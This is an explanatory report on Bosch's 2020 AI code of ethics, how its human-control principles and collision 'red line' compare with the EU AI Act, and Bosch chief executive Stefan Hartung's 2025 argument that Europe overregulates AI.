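# Bosch's AI code of ethics and its criticism of the EU AI Act

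## Bosch, its AI research centre and the EU AI Act

Robert Bosch GmbH, a German engineering group, published a code of ethics for artificial intelligence in February 2020, when the European Union had no binding rules on the subject. The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, became law in 2024 and sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. In June 2025 Stefan Hartung, then Bosch's chief executive, said that Europe was delaying its AI future through excessive regulation, although he called the aim of the rules correct. Bosch mostly sells machines, and much of its AI is built into cars, tools, appliances and factory equipment. EU safety law covered many of these products long before any AI law was drafted.

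### The company, its owners and its chief executives

Robert Bosch opened a workshop for precision mechanics and electrical engineering in Stuttgart in 1886. The company that grew out of it reported about 413,000 employees at the end of 2025, some 82,000 of them in research and development, and sales of 91 billion euros that year. It has four business sectors: Mobility, Industrial Technology, Consumer Goods, and Energy and Building Technology. Mobility, which supplies carmakers, is the largest, with reported sales of 55.8 billion euros in 2025, roughly 60 percent of the total. Rules for AI in vehicles therefore matter more to the group than rules for AI in household appliances.

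A charitable foundation, Robert Bosch Stiftung, holds 94 percent of Bosch's share capital, and a Bosch family company and Robert Bosch GmbH itself hold the rest. A trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, holds most of the votes. Its task, which goes back to the founder's will, is to protect the company's long-term existence and financial independence. Bosch says this arrangement lets it plan far ahead and invest heavily before returns arrive.

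Three chief executives (formally, chairmen of the board of management) have led Bosch since it wrote the code. Volkmar Denner, in office from July 2012, presented the code at a company conference in Berlin in February 2020, according to Autocar Pro's *Bosch sets ethical guidelines for use of AI*. He also set a target that by 2025 every Bosch product should contain AI or have been developed or made with it. Hartung succeeded him on 1 January 2022. Hartung and his board colleague Tanja Rueckert gave the speech that contains the criticism of the AI Act at a technology day on Bosch's IT campus on 24 June 2025. Hartung and Rueckert (2025) also reported in *AI that gets things moving* that the whole portfolio had already met Denner's target for two years.

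Hartung left at his own request on 30 June 2026. The change was a surprise because Bosch had announced a five-year renewal of his contract the previous October, More and Orusov reported for Reuters in *Bosch names Christian Fischer as CEO in unexpected leadership change*. His deputy, Christian Fischer, took over on 1 July. From January 2027, a new head of communications and governmental affairs will report directly to Fischer.

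### The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence

Bosch founded its AI research unit, the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI), on 1 January 2017 and planned to invest some 300 million euros in it by 2021. Bosch's early fact sheet *Research on artificial intelligence* lists about 150 people in Renningen (Germany), Bengaluru (India), and Sunnyvale and Pittsburgh (United States). BCAI's later self-description, *About Us*, gives a headcount of 270 and also lists staff in Israel and China. In June 2025 Hartung gave the sites as Renningen, Pittsburgh, Bengaluru and Haifa, and said some 5,000 people worked on AI across the whole group.

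The centre began with machine learning, software that finds patterns in large amounts of data, much of it from sensors. Bosch named automated driving, robotics and predictive maintenance (using a machine's data to predict when it will need repair) as early uses. The centre takes projects from basic research through to products and can draw on data from more than 230 Bosch plants.

The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence says it researches "safe, robust, secure and explainable AI". A robust system keeps working when its inputs differ from the examples it learned from, for example because a camera lens is dirty or somebody has tampered with the image. An explainable system lets a person find out why it produced a given output. Both properties matter more when the software moves a vehicle or a robot arm than when it drafts a letter, and EU lawmakers were later concerned with both.

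When Bosch opened its Pittsburgh laboratory in June 2018, it hired Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chief scientist for AI. One of his specialities was robustness. He was looking for learning methods that could provably resist adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes small changes to an input so that the system misreads it. Bosch planned a team of up to 20 experts in Pittsburgh by the end of 2019 and promised the university more than $8 million for research through 2023, according to the university's *CMU Partners with Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence To Accelerate AI Research* (2018). Kolter kept his university post and directed the Bosch-funded projects there.

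Bosch made a similar arrangement in Germany a year later. It gave Frank Hutter's group at the University of Freiburg (2019) 6.4 million euros in funding until the end of 2022. The group works on automating the design of machine-learning systems so that people without special training can use them. Hutter set the research programme, and his group was to publish its findings and release its software openly.

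### Christoph Peylo and trust in AI

Christoph Peylo joined Bosch in 2017, after years at Deutsche Telekom, to set up its AI research centre, BCAI. He was its global head when the Pittsburgh laboratory opened in June 2018 and still held the post in June 2019. By October 2022 he was running a Bosch project called Digital Trust. By 2024 he was the group's Chief Cyber Security Officer, according to a conference biography, IAPP's *Christoph Peylo*. He also served on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, so Bosch was represented in the discussions that preceded the law.

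Peylo (2022), in *Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance*, linked that panel to the Act, saying the Commission had adopted the group's idea that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. He started from the premise that the digital world has no "natural trust". People come to trust a product through long experience or outside assurance, and digital products change too quickly for experience alone to be enough. He argued that poor security in connected devices had already damaged public confidence and that legislators were responding to this. He treated laws and standards as formal expressions of what society expects. In an undated CyberCompare interview, *Christoph Peylo*, he added that building AI into everyday products makes their security and reliability harder to ensure, although AI can also help to protect them.

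Peylo's practical proposal was a label that grades an AI product from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, published the specification for it in April 2022. Peylo had helped to initiate the specification, and experts from BASF, Siemens, SAP and several universities had helped to write it. VDE (2022) took the idea from the energy labels on household appliances.

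*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) bases the grades on breaking each value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into facts that an assessor can observe. Under transparency, for example, one criterion is the documentation of data sets, and one indicator is whether the developer has recorded where the data came from. A developer with structured datasheets on who collected the data and how they collected and handled it gets an A, while one with no record gets a G. The specification sets no pass mark, so buyers decide how much trustworthiness they need. Peylo hoped that the label would become a European standard and an easy way for customers to see that a product complied with the AI Act. Peylo, a senior Bosch manager, was thus presenting regulation and standards in 2022 as a way to gain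 customers' trust, a view that Hartung partly shared three years later.

BCAI has since had other leadership. Creative Destruction Lab's biography *Michael Fausten* describes Fausten, a Bosch senior vice president who mentors start-ups in its programme, as leading the centre "most recently", so it is unclear whether he still does. Bosch's undated vacancy notice *Director for Artificial Intelligence Research (SL2, f/m/div.)* describes a role leading more than 80 scientists and engineers. The research topics now include large language models and agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

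### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act places duties on companies that develop AI systems ("providers") and organisations that use them ("deployers"). These duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. Most systems pose little risk and are subject to few duties.

Hartung and Rueckert presented a Bosch breakdown service in which AI handles the caller's request. It works in dozens of languages and dialects, resolves 40 percent of cases directly and can take the caller's mood into account. When a person has to take over, the data is ready. Bosch offers similar systems for lifts and for emergency telephones on motorways.

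The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which lawmakers added later, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and takes effect in December 2026. The breakdown service assesses customers' moods, so the workplace ban does not apply to it. If Bosch used the same function to monitor the emotions of its own call-centre staff, the ban would apply, with a narrow exception for medical and safety reasons.

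The Act permits high-risk AI systems, with conditions. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also show that the system complies before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is by having a use listed in an annex to the Act. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and access to essential services. It includes emotion recognition if the system infers emotions from biometric data such as the voice. The breakdown service is therefore probably high-risk if it gauges mood from a caller's tone, but probably not if it uses only the caller's choice of words. Rueckert did not explain which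 method Bosch uses. The version for motorway telephones may also fall under a separate entry for AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching help. A provider can avoid the high-risk classification by documenting that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The laws cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other products. Whether the lift version of the service is high-risk would therefore depend on whether an AI that answers a trapped passenger is a safety component. Under the definition enacted in 2024, a component qualifies if its failure endangers people's health or safety, and a lawyer could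 argue either way about whether this AI meets that test. A variant of these rules applies to vehicles and leaves most of the detail to vehicle law.

The Act's transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People must be told that they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious, so the breakdown service has to tell callers. Anyone who uses a permitted emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial.

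The Act has separate rules for models that can perform many different tasks (general-purpose models), such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Hartung said that Bosch prefers to build on its partners' language models instead of developing its own. The partner is then responsible for meeting the rules on the model, and Bosch for meeting those on the system it builds with that model.

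The maximum fine under the AI Act is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and 15 million euros or 3 percent for most other breaches, whichever is higher in each case. Based on Bosch's 2025 sales, its maximum fines would be about 6.4 billion and 2.7 billion euros.

### Harmonised standards and the original timetable

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but engineers cannot test a product against the word "appropriate". The EU usually addresses this problem with harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These can specify what to measure, how to measure it and what to record. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal,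 authorities must presume that products following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. DIN, the German standards body, expected standards to provide objective methods that make development in the mobility sector testable.

Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but they must then prove compliance another way, with less certainty that an authority will agree. The lack of a standard also changes the procedure for some systems. The provider of a high-risk emotion recognition system, for example, may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards, but must use an outside assessor if none exist and the Commission has issued no substitute specifications. If the breakdown service turns out to be high-risk, a late standard would delay Bosch and cost it money even if the service never changed. The VDE label could not replace a harmonised standard by itself,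 because a voluntary specification from a group of companies and researchers carries no legal presumption of compliance.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023 and adopted the text in the spring of 2024. The enacted version staggered the start dates:

| Date | What the 2024 text provided for |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
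| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans apply; providers and deployers must see that their staff understand AI sufficiently |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules begin, including transparency duties and duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems under product safety law |

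Makers of physical products had three years from the Act's entry into force to prepare, a year longer than providers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. When Hartung spoke in June 2025, the August 2026 deadline for those providers was a little over thirteen months away. The EU has since postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems.

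## What the 2020 code of ethics commits Bosch to

Bosch published its code on 19 February 2020, fourteen months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The public text fills two pages. Bosch (2020) titled the German version an overview ("im Überblick"), so a longer internal document may exist. The English version is Bosch's *In brief*. A separate press release, Bosch's *AI code of ethics*, adds statements by executives and product examples, and its claims are broader than those in the code.

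In the press release, Denner said that AI should serve people and that the code gave staff clear guidance for developing intelligent products. Michael Bolle, then chief digital officer and chief technology officer, gave a more commercial reason: "If AI is a black box, then people won't trust it."

### Principles and criteria for use

The code has five principles for AI products. Every product should reflect the company motto, "Invented for life", which Bosch explains as combining innovation with social responsibility. AI should be a tool for people and should not make decisions about them without human control. Products should be safe, robust and explainable. They should also be trustworthy. Developers should obey the law and use ethical principles as a guide, though the code does not specify which principles.

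Bosch adds four criteria for use. Neither a product nor its use should conflict with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the use must be legal in every country for which Bosch made the product. Bosch's own use should fit the company's values, and products should follow the motto by inspiring enthusiasm, improving quality of life and conserving natural resources.

Most of this is aspiration. In the German text, six of the nine principles and criteria use "soll" (should) or "wollen" (want to). Only the criterion on obeying national law, which Bosch has to do anyway, uses "muss" (must). The English translation also uses "must" for the motto, which makes kindling people's enthusiasm a duty, while the German states it only as an aim. Bolle later described the code as stricter than its wording. In the foreword to Bosch's *KI-Zukunftskompass 2020* (2020), a brochure about a survey of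 German attitudes to AI, he wrote that Bosch had committed itself to AI that must be safe, robust and comprehensible.

The German code uses the word "nachvollziehbar", whose closest English equivalent is "comprehensible". Engineers can make a system comprehensible by recording its data, versions and design decisions, so that a colleague can retrace how it works. The English code uses "explainable", which is usually narrower and concerns the reasons for a particular output. With good records, a neural network that reads camera images could arguably be comprehensible without being explainable.

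Bosch's published code has no explicit rule on training data or discrimination, though its reference to human rights covers discrimination indirectly. Continental, another German car supplier, announced its own code four months later. In *Ethics Regulations for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Continental's automotive technology chief, Dirk Abendroth, said that AI-based decisions must always be nondiscriminatory, and the company raised questions about where data comes from and how developers process and store it.

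### Who decides when a car brakes by itself

The code describes three forms of human control. Under "human-in-command", AI is purely a tool, and people decide at all times when and how to use its results. The code's example is a machine that helps people with classification tasks. If the software labels a part as faulty, a worker can inspect the part and disagree. The worker has real control only if they check the parts instead of accepting every label.

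Under "human-in-the-loop", the AI makes decisions that people can directly influence or change. The press release's example is parking assistance. The driver has practical as well as formal control, because they are in the car, can see where it is going and can stop it.

Under "human-on-the-loop", people set the parameters for a decision during development and then delegate the decision to the product. Bosch gives emergency braking as its example and acknowledges that nobody can intervene in the decision. Engineers test afterwards whether the system stayed within its parameters, and adjust them if necessary.

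Whether this leaves people in charge depends on the version of the principle. In the German code, AI should not decide *about* people without a human "Kontrollinstanz", a supervising authority. The English code extends this to decisions that *affect* people and calls for a human "arbiter". In the press release, humans should be the "ultimate arbiter" of any AI-based decision. A supervising authority can do its job by setting rules and inspecting results, so emergency braking fits the German wording fairly well. An arbiter decides each case, and just before a collision the software does that alone. Bosch has a good reason for this design, since the system is meant for the seconds when a driver has failed to react. Still, the claim that people are the ultimate arbiter is wrong for this product, because they are responsible only for the brake's rules, which is a weaker form of control.

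The code lets people affected by a human-on-the-loop system's decision seek a review, a safeguard the press release leaves out. The German text gives them access to a "menschliche Überprüfungsinstanz" (human review body). The English text lets them "appeal for review" but does not say that a human will hear the appeal, although it adds that people check decisions retrospectively. The press release mentions only the engineers' tests, which protect future road users by finding faults in the product. But a cyclist hit by the car, or a driver whose car braked for no reason and caused a rear-end collision, needs somebody to examine that particular event and give an answer. The code does not say whom they should ask or what a reviewer could do for them.

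Review after the event works better for reversible decisions, such as the rejection of a job application. Since 2018, EU data protection law had already given people a right to human intervention in some of these decisions when they were fully automated.

Bolle found support for the code in the brochure's survey, in which 85 percent of 1,000 respondents agreed that people should always be able to correct AI decisions. If "correct" means stopping a decision in time, those respondents wanted more control than Bosch's emergency brake allows.

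### The red line in an unavoidable collision

Bosch writes of "red lines", but the only one it names in the code is a ban on AI weighing the lives of individuals or groups against each other. In an interview at a conference of the analyst firm KuppingerCole (2022), a Bosch machine-learning specialist linked this rule to the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. She said Bosch would not bring to market a product that required such a choice.

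Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) had put similar questions to an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains twenty rules, several of which help to test Bosch's red line. Suppose an automated car comes round a bend and cannot stop before it reaches three people in its lane. It could swerve onto the pavement and kill one bystander instead. The commission rejected this because nobody may offset victims against one another or sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk. Bosch's rule also forbids it. If the car could swerve into an empty parked van, the commission would require it to accept the property damage, and Bosch's rule does not prevent this.

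The answers may differ when everyone is already in danger, for example when the car must hit either three people or one. The commission thought it reasonable to demand the course that costs the fewest lives in such cases, but its members did not fully agree and recommended further study. Read literally, Bosch's red line forbids the software to choose based on the number of people it would hit. The car will still hit somebody, so engineers need another rule, such as braking as hard as possible and staying in the lane. A car following that rule could kill three people when it could have killed only one.

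The commission also thought it could be justifiable for manufacturers to program software in advance to reduce the number of casualties, if this lowered the risk for every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand. Bosch's code is compatible with some of this programming. If engineers study crash statistics and choose the braking strategy with the fewest deaths, they have weighed the lives themselves, and the AI only follows their rule. Software that estimates the number of victims on each possible path during an emergency would be weighing lives itself, which the code appears to forbid.

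The specialist's market test is hard to apply, since almost any car that steers itself in traffic could face such a situation. It makes more sense as a ban on designs that rely on comparing victims. The commission's main demand was also preventive, that manufacturers build cars that drive defensively so that dilemmas do not arise. Peylo noted in 2022 that German road traffic law requires accident-prevention systems that take fundamental values into account. Since 2021 that law has prohibited autonomous vehicles from weighting lives by personal characteristics. It does not expressly prohibit them from considering how many lives are at stake, so Bosch's code, taken literally, is stricter than the law.

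### The code compared with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain its main technical requirements for high-risk systems. The code shares several of their aims but has few of their procedures.

| Article | Requirement for a high-risk system | Closest passage in Bosch's code |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it | Products should be safe |
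| 10: data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Only the general reference to human rights |
| 11: documentation | Write technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date | None |
| 12: records | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | None, although reviewing a decision afterwards requires some record |
| 13: transparency | Enable deployers to interpret the output, and give them instructions | Products should be explainable |
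| 14: human oversight | Enable people to oversee the system effectively during use | The three forms of human control |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of all three | Products should be safe and robust |

Bosch's code and the AI Act are closest on human oversight, but Article 14 of the Act is more specific. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Act also requires providers to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which is the weakness of the classification example. These duties apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so Article 14, like the code, does not require a human decision in every case.

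Human-in-command and human-in-the-loop systems could meet Article 14 if Bosch designs them well. A human-on-the-loop system would usually need more than the code provides. For example, software that rejected job applicants by preset criteria, with a person reviewing only appeals, would fit Bosch's definition of human-on-the-loop. But recruitment software is generally high-risk, so Article 14 would also require someone to monitor it in operation and be able to stop it.

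Bosch's examples from the road largely fall outside this comparison because Articles 9 to 15 of the 2024 text do not apply directly to vehicles. Vehicles need type approval, an official certification that a vehicle model meets safety rules before it goes on sale. The EU must instead take those articles into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The code differs most from the AI Act in enforcement. The Act requires an outside assessment for some high-risk systems, lets people complain to a public authority and provides for fines. The published code names no auditor, complaints body or sanction. It also includes almost none of the testing and documentation duties that Hartung later complained about.

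Under Bosch's *Code of Conduct* for employees, a breach of internal regulations can lead to dismissal or the loss of a bonus. An engineer who ignored the 2020 AI code might therefore face discipline if Bosch counts it among those regulations, though the Code of Conduct's short passage on AI does not mention it. Outsiders can also use the company's whistleblowing system, anonymously if they wish, as Bosch explains on its US website. But Bosch states that third parties cannot derive any rights from the Code of Conduct, so a customer could not enforce the AI code.

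The AI code is broader than the Act in one respect, because it covers every Bosch AI product, including low-risk ones and those Bosch sells only outside the EU.

### Training, internal guidance and outside scrutiny

In 2020 Bosch planned to train 20,000 employees in AI within two years and to include the code in the programme. Bosch's *From research to application* reports that 26,500 people had completed courses for managers, engineers or AI users by about 2023. Bosch (2025) put the total since 2019 at more than 65,000, about 16 percent of its workforce. The company exceeded its target of 20,000, but neither later announcement mentions the code, and attendance figures cannot show whether the courses changed any product.

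The most detailed account of the code in practice is an undated talk by a Bosch employee that KuppingerCole published. BCAI led working groups of people from security, automated driving, auditing and quality management, who wrote guidance on subjects such as running Bosch's own AI products and deploying other companies'. A project team first asks which of the three forms of control its system uses, to get an initial idea of how critical the system is. The team then asks whom the system affects, what hardware, software and data it involves, whether it keeps learning, and who is responsible for it.

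The speaker used a navigation system to show why the question about affected people is harder than it looks. The driver wants the fastest route, but that route may send traffic past the gardens of people who never bought the product. She said project leaders often told her they wanted to comply with the code but did not know how. Bosch hoped to set up an ethics committee that could advise on individual cases, but had not yet done so.

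More recent sources suggest that Bosch has not finished this work. *Responsible AI* (2025), from the software subsidiary Bosch Global Software Technologies, describes Sure.AI, a review platform under development that is meant to check models for bias, explainability and robustness, monitor them after release and produce a single report. The paper takes its principles from the AI Act and from American and international guidelines, and does not mention the 2020 code. Transform's *Dr. Philipp Schott*, a conference biography of Bosch's chief expert for AI governance, describes him as helping to establish a global governance framework for the company. The code appears unchanged, since the version on the BCAI website, *Code of Ethics for AI*, still lists the original five principles.

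There appears to be no independent study of whether Bosch follows its code. *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (2020) examined codes from Google, Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Acxiom, but not Bosch's, which came out the same month as the paper. Almost everything known about how the code is used therefore comes from Bosch or its employees.

### Voluntary codes and "ethics washing"

A company can write a code much faster than a parliament can pass a law. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and Bosch's engineers were building AI products throughout. A company also knows its own products, so it can give staff advice that fits them. Jim Morrish, an industry analyst who attended the launch, called Bosch's principles pragmatic and sensible. In *AI and IoT grab the attention at Bosch Connected World*, Morrish (2020) wrote that he wanted the industry to act on trust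 before "the accountants and lawyers of this world set the agenda". He had taken part in Bosch's Digital Trust Forum, a group of experts from industry bodies and other organisations, so he was not a neutral observer.

Morrish's argument also shows why critics distrust such codes. Critics use "ethics washing" to describe principles that a company publishes to look responsible or to keep lawmakers away, while its work continues as before. Research on other companies gives some grounds for suspicion. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes a widespread concern that companies seldom explain in detail how they will carry out their principles. *Doing versus saying*, a study of large global firms, found that practical measures were "scattered across firms". Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) likewise found that companies lacked systems for introducing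 AI ethically. That finding draws on data from 2,972 companies, according to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, so it describes companies in general and cannot show whether the same is true of Bosch.

Some companies have published more about procedure than Bosch has. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* reports that SAP, the German software company, proposed an ethics steering committee and an advisory panel. A later SAP document (2022) includes a section on reviewing individual uses of AI.

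Defenders of Bosch can point to its training and working groups, which cost money and would be unnecessary if the code were only publicity. Its commercial motive does not prove bad faith either. The speaker in the KuppingerCole talk named damage to reputation and lost revenue as risks of unethical AI, and a company that fears those losses has a reason to keep its word. But that incentive is weaker when outsiders cannot see a breach, and they would rarely know how Bosch had set a brake's parameters or what an internal review had found.

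The charge of ethics washing is therefore unproven in Bosch's case, but Bosch has not published enough to refute it. There seems to be no public example of a product that Bosch changed or abandoned because of the code. Its own polling suggests that voluntary promises may not satisfy the public. Bosch's *India Takes The Lead in AI Education* (2025) reports that 86 percent of respondents saw a need for binding codes of conduct on companies' use of AI. Bosch could answer much of the criticism by publishing its review questions and the number of projects it has altered or stopped as a result.

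## Hartung's argument that Europe overregulates AI

Hartung criticised the AI Act in a few paragraphs of a long speech about Bosch's AI products. Bosch published the prepared text, dated 24 June 2025, with the note "Check against delivery", so his spoken words may have differed. The text includes his claim that Europe is "unnecessarily delaying its AI future with excessive regulation". His best-known phrase, that Europeans will "regulate ourselves to death", is not in the text. It comes from a Reuters report by Wissenbach, Ersen and Murray, which dates his warning to Wednesday, 25 June. Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *Bosch CEO warns Europe against over-regulating AI* (2025) repeats the Reuters wording almost exactly, so it is not independent confirmation. The trade publication WardsAuto (2025) quotes several sentences in slightly different words from the prepared text, but not this phrase.

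### The steps of the argument

Hartung began by calling uniform EU rules for trustworthy AI "fundamentally correct", because AI should serve people and will be profitable only if customers trust it. Bosch has told German lawmakers much the same. In its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *Forderung einer vertrauensfördernden EU Regulierung von KI (AI-Act)* (2024), it asks for regulation that builds trust and matches each system's risk. The entry was still current in June 2026.

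He objected to how the EU was carrying this out. He said that companies need clear guidelines and defined standards, but that these would arrive much later than planned. In his view, the delay was causing confusion, especially about high-risk systems, in which he included automated driving. The Act also requires companies to test, monitor and document their systems continuously. He argued that this "mixture of bureaucracy and strict but unclear requirements" made Europe much less attractive to AI companies than other regions. He warned that a society without outstanding AI of its own would depend on others, and that Europe would lose "security and sovereignty" later if it lacked courage now.

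The prepared text proposes no change to the law. It says Europe needs more than "cautious regulation" and then turns to AI education. Only the report by Wissenbach and colleagues includes the recommendation that lawmakers limit themselves to a framework for the most important points.

That recommendation partly conflicts with the complaint about unclear rules, because a shorter law usually leaves companies more to interpret. Lawmakers could meet both demands by imposing few duties and providing a precise standard for each, but companies would then depend even more on the standards being ready on time.

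### How late the standards were

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the Act by April 2025, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. They missed that date, and Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported that month that the work would probably run into 2026. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, when the duties for listed high-risk systems were due to begin. When Hartung spoke, companies could therefore expect the standards no earlier than the month they had to comply.

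The work slipped again, and in October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the new target, about a year and a half after the original deadline. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must still check each finished standard against the Act before companies can rely on it.

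The EU has since accepted this part of Hartung's case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, says that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". But late standards are a stronger reason to postpone the duties, as the EU did in July 2026, than to abolish them. Industry also has some responsibility for the standards. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, points out in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that companies have a large say in how these standards put the law into practice.

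### Automated vehicles under the AI Act

Hartung was right that the Act classes much of the AI in automated driving as high-risk. Software that triggers an emergency brake, for example, is high-risk because it is a safety component of a car, and cars need outside approval before sale. But the classification has little direct effect on Bosch, because the Act leaves the regulation of vehicles to vehicle safety law.

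The EU AI Act's *Annex I* divides product safety laws into two sections, and both of the main EU regulations on type approval for cars are in Section B. For Section B products, the original version of *Article 2* applied only the classification rule, a review clause, the articles that amend vehicle law and other sector laws, and an article on supervised test environments, which applied only once the sector law had taken over the Act's requirements. Hartung criticised the duties to test, monitor and document, but these did not apply to Section B products, so Bosch did not have to prepare the Act's technical documentation for its emergency brake.

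The Act affects the brake only through future vehicle rules, which must take the Act's technical requirements into account. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that these rules need not take into account the Act's separate obligations for providers and deployers, which include running a quality management system. A future vehicle rule might require the brake's software to keep certain logs, and an approval authority would check them under vehicle law.

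Carmakers and their suppliers already follow international standards on functional safety and UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates, so they would have to test and document a brake even without the AI Act.

Hartung could fairly reply that nobody knows what the future vehicle rules will require. The 2026 amendment says only that sector laws will take over the Act's requirements "in due course". This uncertainty is a problem for a supplier that designs hardware years before the car goes on sale. But it comes from the unfinished vehicle rules, and the AI Act's standards alone would not solve it.

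Other Bosch products would have supported his argument better. The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A, which covers gas appliances and in 2025 also covered machinery. If AI controls when a boiler cuts off the gas after a fault, that AI could be high-risk, and Bosch would then have to meet all the requirements.

### The complaints of Bosch's head of IT law

Philipp Haas, Bosch's head of IT law, made more specific criticisms at a data protection conference in Munich. His slides (Haas, 2024, in *KI-Gesetz*) are dated February 2024 in the footer but cite a German cabinet decision of 13 November 2024, so he must have finished them after that.

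Haas's first complaint was about the Act's definitions, particularly that of an "AI system". Under the Act, such a system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce an output, but no minimum level of autonomy is given. An engineer may not be able to tell from this wording whether the Act applies to a heating control that adjusts itself using a formula fitted to old data.

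He also criticised undefined legal terms, such as "no significant risk" in Article 6(3), which can exempt systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If Bosch used software to sort job applications by language, it could argue that this is a narrow procedural task and therefore exempt. If the software also ranked the applicants, the exemption would almost certainly not apply, but there are many cases in between. The Commission published its first detailed draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, according to SKW Schwarz's *High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). That was eighteen months after Haas's talk and less than three months before the original deadline for systems on the list.

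Haas then listed the duties for high-risk systems, from risk management throughout a system's life to quality management. Bosch can hardly object to all of these duties in principle, since its own code relies on later checks of products that make decisions on their own. It objects to how much the Act requires and how much of that a company must prove to an authority.

Haas conceded that the number of regulated systems might be manageable, but he called the duties for providers of high-risk systems considerable. Meyers also expects high-risk uses to be a small minority. The Act probably imposes few or no duties for several products that Hartung praised in his speech, including an oven that recognises dishes, a wall scanner and a range display for e-bikes. It is therefore likely to burden Bosch heavily for a few products and lightly for most.

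### Can the AI Act explain Europe's three models?

Hartung supported his warning with Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The index counted 40 significant AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

The Act's duties cannot have caused this gap directly, because none of them applied in 2024. The draft had been public since 2021, and some investors may have stayed away in anticipation of the law, but a count of models cannot show whether they did.

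The comparison with China weakens Hartung's argument. According to Haas's slides, China has had rules on generative AI since August 2023. Chinese developers thus worked under binding rules throughout 2024 and still produced five times as many significant models as Europeans did. This shows that a country can regulate AI and still produce many models, though it does not prove the AI Act harmless, because the Chinese rules differ from the EU's.

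Moving abroad would not free a developer from the Act either, because the Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. It also exempts research and development before a product goes on sale. The Act therefore gives companies more reason to delay products in Europe than to move their laboratories. Meyers reports that technology firms seem to have slowed or paused some European launches, partly because of the Act.

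Capital and computing power probably explain more of the gap. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, and since almost no AI firms are profitable, they need investors who can wait for returns. In January 2025 President Trump announced private investment of up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, and soon afterwards the EU presented plans to mobilise up to €200 billion. Both announcements came after 2024, the year Hartung cited, so they indicate the difference in scale but cannot explain that year's count.

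Market size matters too, because although the EU is large, a company expanding across it may meet a different reading of the rules in each country. Meyers warns that this happened with EU data protection law and could happen again with the AI Act, whose enforcement is split among many authorities. Demand is also limited, with only about 13.5 percent of European firms using AI. Citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Meyers concludes that other factors seem to contribute much more than regulation to Europe's weak growth.

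The number of significant models is a poor measure of what Hartung wanted, because Europe could achieve it while developing few large models. He said that Europe's advantage lay in its industrial experience and data, and that Bosch would rather use its partners' language models than develop its own.
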